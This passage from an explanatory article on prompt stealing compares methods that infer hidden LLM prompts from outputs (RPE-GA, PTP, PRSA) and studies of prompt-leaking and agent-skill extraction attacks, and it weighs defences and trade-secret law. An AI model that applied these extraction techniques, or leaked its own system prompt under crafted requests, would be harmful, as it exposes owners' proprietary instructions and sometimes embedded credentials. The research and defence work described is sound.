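The new model then trains briefly on real prompts joined to the target's responses, with the joined text also reversed. To recover a prompt, it continues a reversed response, and reversing the continuation gives the guess. PTP needs only one response, but generating the training texts takes about 38 million tokens for each pass through the vocabulary.

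The target was Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the test used 100 prompts from ShareGPT. Suhail and colleagues retrained output2prompt on this model's outputs. They also put every recovered prompt back into the target and compared the new response with the original one:

| | Prompt cosine | Prompt BLEU | Response cosine | Response BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
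| PTP | 86.1 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 64.9 |
| output2prompt, tuned on ShareGPT | 89.4 | 40.6 | 86.2 | 33.6 |
| output2prompt, not tuned on ShareGPT | 87.7 | 34.3 | 83.8 | 27.9 |
| RPE-GA | 65.3 | 2.4 | 88.8 | 14.4 |

RPE-GA's prompts were the least similar to the originals, by more than 20 points. Even the version of output2prompt that was not trained on ShareGPT prompts scored higher. This reverses the ranking in Li and Klabjan's tests. When the responses were compared by meaning, RPE-GA did as well as PTP, since the difference of 0.7 is well within the margin of error.

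RPE-GA's scoring rule makes this pattern likely, because it rewards similar responses regardless of the prompt's wording. One ShareGPT prompt asked for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for the brand Semilac. The response included campaign goals, attractive images and partnerships with influencers. A candidate prompt that asked for a numbered list on goals, images and influencers would probably reproduce this response better than one that asked only for campaign steps, as the user did. RPE-GA would therefore score the longer candidate higher, although it is further from what the user typed.

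PTP scored high on response BLEU because its recovered prompts often reproduced the original response nearly word for word. This could happen only if the target answered a given prompt in nearly the same way every time. A method that recovers the exact prompt then gets nearly the same response back, while a good paraphrase gets the same content in different words. BLEU therefore penalises RPE-GA heavily for differences in wording that someone copying the prompt might not care about.

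Such uniform responses may also have given RPE-GA too little evidence, since five near-copies reveal little more about a prompt than one output does. Suhail and colleagues do not report how many outputs RPE-GA received or which model ran it, though they say that they used its strongest reported configuration and that it queries "a powerful LLM". RPE-GA would have been at a serious disadvantage with a weak model or a single output. They also do not name the embedding model behind their cosine scores, so the 65.3 here may not be on the same scale as the 80.1 in Li and Klabjan's tests.

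PTP also had an advantage because Suhail and colleagues tuned it on 400 other prompts from ShareGPT. When they tuned it on a different collection, its prompt BLEU on ShareGPT fell from 63.1 to 25.8, still about ten times RPE-GA's score. But its response BLEU fell to 13.3, slightly below RPE-GA's 14.4, so most of PTP's lead on responses came from tuning on similar prompts. PTP's prompt BLEU also depended on the target model, and was only 17 on responses from Llama 2 Chat.

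Suhail and colleagues also report "exact match" scores of 64.8 for PTP and 0.64 for RPE-GA, and define an exact match as a recovered prompt identical to the original. PTP's score does not show that it recovered 65 of the 100 prompts word for word. A simple share of 100 prompts would be a whole number, and neither score is. An average of such shares over several runs could be fractional, but it could not be higher than the average BLEU, because an identical prompt gets the maximum score on every measure of overlap. PTP's BLEU is 63.1, which is lower than 64.8. The exact match score may instead be the share of individual tokens that match.

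No published test of RPE appears to use a model from 2026. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat were old when the EMNLP version came out, and Qwen3-0.6B is tiny by current standards. A newer model running RPE-GA would probably write better first guesses and identify more of the differences between responses. A newer model answering the hidden prompt could make recovery harder, though, if it followed instructions such as "do not write explanations" more strictly and its responses therefore contained fewer clues.

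## What does this mean for people who keep their prompts secret?

A recovered prompt can be useful without matching the original. Li and Klabjan tested one such use, turning an admired text into a prompt for similar texts on other subjects. They used RPE-GA to recover prompts from a marketing plan for an energy drink, the design of the video game *Don't Starve*, and the lyrics of Taylor Swift's "Cruel Summer" and Metallica's "Master of Puppets". They then edited the prompts for new subjects. For example, they changed the energy-drink prompt to request a plan to sell smartphones to people over 65.

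For comparison, the researchers wrote a second text on each subject from a standard template. College students unknown to the researchers read each pair blind and chose the text they preferred.

| | Pairs | Votes for the RPE text |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing plans | 3 | 19 of 21 |
| Game designs | 3 | 16 of 21 |
| Song lyrics | 6 | 31 of 42 |

The RPE text won all 12 pairs, but each pair had only seven votes, and it won three of them by four to three. Li and Klabjan do not say whether the same students judged every pair. If they did, a few people's tastes could explain much of the agreement.

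The test also compared RPE only with the template. A more demanding test would have given the model the energy-drink plan itself and asked for a similar plan for smartphones, which takes one call and no recovered prompt. If this worked equally well, the main benefit of RPE here would be a prompt that people can read, edit and reuse.

People wrote the two songs, so there was no original prompt to find. The study is evidence that RPE can turn a text into a reusable prompt, but it does not test whether RPE can recover a secret one.

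### Prompts that people sell

The closest test on real products used PRSA, which Yang and colleagues first described in 2024 and had extended to two commercial services by June 2025, PromptBase and OpenAI's GPT Store. PromptBase is a marketplace with more than 130,000 prompts, where sellers typically show buyers one example input and its output. The GPT Store offers apps built on hidden system prompts.

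PRSA's first phase identifies what a language model tends to miss when it guesses prompts of a given kind. Yang and colleagues collected about 50 public prompts in each of 18 categories, such as email and advertising. A model guesses each prompt from one input and output, and PRSA runs the guess on the same input. A model then compares the new output with the original on features such as tone, structure and audience. PRSA lists the features that differ noticeably in each category and uses that list to guide the next guesses. For emails, the first guesses mostly missed the topic, style and logical structure. When PRSA attacks a prompt for sale, it has the model describe each listed feature of the seller's sample and write a prompt to match.

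The second phase removes details of the sample input from the guessed prompt, such as the mobile phone in a sample advertisement. PRSA finds words in the guess that are close in meaning to the nouns in the input. It blanks out different numbers of these words, runs each version, and keeps the one whose output is most like the sample output.

To measure success, Yang and colleagues bought 360 prompts from PromptBase. They ran each original and its substitute three times on each of two test inputs and compared the outputs by meaning, grammar and structure. To account for the model's natural variation, they also divided each similarity score by the similarity among the original prompt's outputs.

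A substitute counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 for meaning and for grammar, and at least 0.9 for structure. Yang and colleagues chose these thresholds because they best matched judgements, mostly by ChatGPT, of whether the substitute did the same job. The test needs only outputs, so they could also apply it to 100 popular GPT Store apps whose system prompts they could not see. All 100 reportedly had instructions against leaks.

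They compared PRSA with several other methods, including PLEAK, an automated prompt-leaking attack that works only on apps:

| | PromptBase, GPT-3.5 prompts | PromptBase, GPT-4 prompts | GPT Store apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRSA | 31.7% | 46.1% | 52% |
| output2prompt | 8.3% | 8.9% | 39% |
| Sha and Zhang's method | 6.7% | 17.8% | 14% |
| PLEAK | n/a | n/a | 31% |

PRSA failed on most of the marketplace prompts, but a successful copy still cost much less than the average prompt price of about $4. Including failed attempts, each successful copy cost 5 to 8 cents for GPT-3.5 prompts and about 50 cents for GPT-4 prompts.

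The GPT Store result doesn't measure inference from ordinary answers alone, because PRSA could also query an app for a description of itself. Output2prompt relies on similar queries, which may be why it did much better on apps than on PromptBase, where it had only a single output.

Yang and colleagues did not test RPE, and nobody appears to have tried it on prompts for sale. If a listing showed one example, RPE would have one output instead of five and could not separate the seller's instructions from the sample input.

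### What outputs reveal

A prompt's task, tone and format are hard to hide because they affect every answer. Customers pay for these effects, so a service can't remove them from its outputs without making the product worse.

The exact wording of a prompt is much safer, and so are any worked examples inside it, which Zhang and colleagues say output2prompt may fail to extract exactly. An instruction that no one has triggered, like the historian's "CHANGE" command, leaves no trace in the outputs.

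Yang and colleagues express this limit with mutual information, I(p; y), which measures how much an output y reveals about the prompt p. If the prompt is equally likely to be any of |S| possibilities, the probability P of guessing it wrongly satisfies:

P ≥ 1 − (I(p; y) + log 2) / log |S|

Suppose there are a million equally likely prompts. Identifying one takes about 20 bits of information, or the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions. If the outputs supply only 5 bits, the bound adds one more, so even the best method will be wrong at least about 70% of the time (1 − 6/20). The bound applies to exact recovery. Someone who only needs a functionally equivalent prompt can succeed with less information, because many prompts would be acceptable.

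One of Yang and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. The GPT Store app "Math", which has had over a million conversations, contained a hidden joke in which typing the number 4 in calculator mode started a story told in keyboard symbols. The prompt PRSA recovered included the joke, and the developers confirmed that prompt. Yang and colleagues do not explain how PRSA found the joke. It may have come from the app's description of itself, which would make it closer to a leak than an inference.

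Outputs can also give away facts about the person who wrote the prompt. *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to recover a prompt from a single text or image, then improved it with reinforcement learning that rewarded matching the original wording. On prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, it scored 0.593 on BLEU, compared with 0.256 for output2prompt and 0.333 for simply asking GPT-3.5.

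The network was also tested on medical conversations. In one example, a patient said they had osteomyelitis, a bone infection, and asked which drugs to take. The reply listed only drugs, but the network recovered the question almost word for word, including the diagnosis. This example is hand-picked, and a less refined version of the network invented back pain for another patient. Still, deleting a name or diagnosis from a published answer may not be enough to hide it.

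### Could an AI company refuse to help?

Zhang and colleagues object to attacks that depend on another company's language model, because the attacker doesn't control that model and a new version may be worse at the task or refuse to do it. They were criticizing Sha and Zhang's use of ChatGPT, but the objection also applies to RPE, which ran on GPT-3.5. Output2prompt avoids the problem because its small network runs on the attacker's own computer.

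The objection is weaker than it was in 2024. An attacker can download an open-weight model, and no company can then change it, withdraw it or monitor its use. Many such models are now more capable than GPT-3.5. Even on a hosted model, an attack would be hard to distinguish from an innocent request, since people often ask for a prompt that would produce a text they like.

RPE's scores can be less reliable when it uses a different model from the one behind the secret prompt. In PRSA's tests, using GPT-3.5 to write substitute prompts for a GPT-4 service, or the reverse, lowered similarity by less than 10%. Those two models come from the same company, so the loss could be greater between less similar models.

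### Defences against leaking

Most current defences try to stop a model from repeating its prompt, and one way to do this is to look for suspicious queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a system that first checks each query by itself. It then links similar queries from the same session into a graph, and a neural network checks the graph for signs that someone is trying to extract the same secret in several ways. AdvGuard caught at least 91% of attacks and flagged at most 3.4% of innocent queries.

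It sees only the queries, however, so it cannot detect someone who copies five texts from a company's website.

Leaking remains the more urgent problem for apps. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 apps on each of six commercial platforms and got 1,064 of the 1,200 to reveal their system prompts. About half of the leaked prompts included an instruction to keep them secret. About 1.6% contained credentials such as API keys, the passwords that programs use to access other services. A leak exposes an API key, but RPE could not infer one, because a key is a random string that would normally never affect an answer's wording.

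They also compared seven defences on three open models, scoring leakage and usefulness from 1 to 10. With extra instructions in the prompt, leakage stayed between 5 and 7 and usefulness mostly between 6 and 7.6. Two methods that replace the written prompt with lists of numbers cut leakage to between 1 and 2, but usefulness fell to between 4 and 5.3. Their defence, AREA, keeps the written prompt and adds trained numbers that increase the model's attention to the secrecy instruction. It matched the strongest protection and was over 33% more useful.

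Even perfect protection of this kind would not stop an attacker from inferring a prompt from ordinary answers. Numerical prompts have no wording to steal, but an attacker could try to write an ordinary prompt that produces similar answers. No one seems to have tested RPE against numerical prompts.

The same concerns now apply to skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes scripts and reference files, that AI agents load for particular tasks. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 90,000 published skills in March 2026, and some creators sell theirs. In the paper's tests, crafted requests could often extract a skill's main instruction file. Defences that checked the input, strengthened the agent's instructions and filtered the output reduced leakage substantially, but an attacker can try again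 with little effort and needs to succeed only once. Against a defence that stops 99% of attempts, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

Inferring a skill from finished work would probably be harder than inferring a simple prompt. Much of a skill's value is in the order of its steps and the checks between them, which may not be visible in the final result.

### Defences against inference

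Researchers have tested a few defences that alter the outputs. Yang and colleagues replaced random words in the sample outputs with asterisks. Hiding half the words lowered PRSA's similarity scores for meaning and grammar by over 20%, but the text became hard to read once they hid more than about 30% of the words. A marketplace could still hide part of a sample because buyers only need a preview, but a chatbot can't do the same because it has to give its customers the whole answer.

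Ye, Zhu and colleagues reworded outputs instead. Replacing words with synonyms did not stop their network from recovering the main content of a prompt, but thorough rephrasing did. They support this only with single examples, so it is unclear how often it holds. Rewording might affect RPE differently because ROUGE-1 counts only exact word matches. It would lower the scores of all candidate prompts, but it would protect the original prompt only if it also led RPE to choose or write worse candidates.

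They also considered limiting how many queries a user can make, which would leave an attacker with less training data. With only 20% of the data, their network's BLEU score on Alpaca-GPT4 fell from 0.593 to 0.545. A limit like this would help even less against RPE, which uses no training data and needs five outputs.

### Proving that someone copied a prompt

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want evidence of it. Yang and colleagues tried PromptCARE, an existing method that watermarks a prompt with hidden triggers meant to leave a statistical pattern in the outputs of any copy. They watermarked prompts in six categories, stole them with PRSA and tested the copies' outputs. The test did not confirm the watermark in any category. PRSA writes a new prompt that does the same job, which doesn't require reproducing the triggers. RPE would presumably lose them for the same reason.

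Watermarks have worked better with images. *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, reports that its watermark reliably detected copying of image prompts, even after the images were altered. The paper also found that existing attacks on image prompts were less effective than earlier studies had reported, especially at recovering the parts of a prompt that contribute most to the image. These results may not carry over to text.

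An owner could instead add a harmless quirk to the prompt and look for it in a competitor's product, as mapmakers add fake streets to catch copiers. The quirk would have to appear in ordinary answers to catch someone who reconstructs the prompt from outputs alone, and an attentive copier might notice it there and remove it.

### Trade secret law

In the United States, a company might try to protect its prompt as a trade secret. Under the federal definition (18 U.S.C. § 1839), the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

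The law prohibits acquiring a trade secret by improper means, which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. Section 1839(6) excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". Inferring a prompt from lawfully obtained outputs looks like a clear case of reverse engineering, so a trade secret claim against someone who did only that would probably fail.

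If anyone can work out a prompt from a few outputs, its owner could also have a weaker claim against other people, because a defendant can argue that the prompt was readily ascertainable and so was never a trade secret. The argument would be stronger for a short prompt whose effects are all visible than for a long one with rarely used rules.

Prompt leaking is harder to classify. The statute does not mention language models, so a court would have to decide whether using a deceptive prompt to extract a model's instructions counts as misrepresentation or another improper means.

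A company can also forbid reverse engineering in its terms of service and sue customers who do it for breach of contract. But it has no such claim against a stranger who finds five of its texts online and never agreed to the terms.
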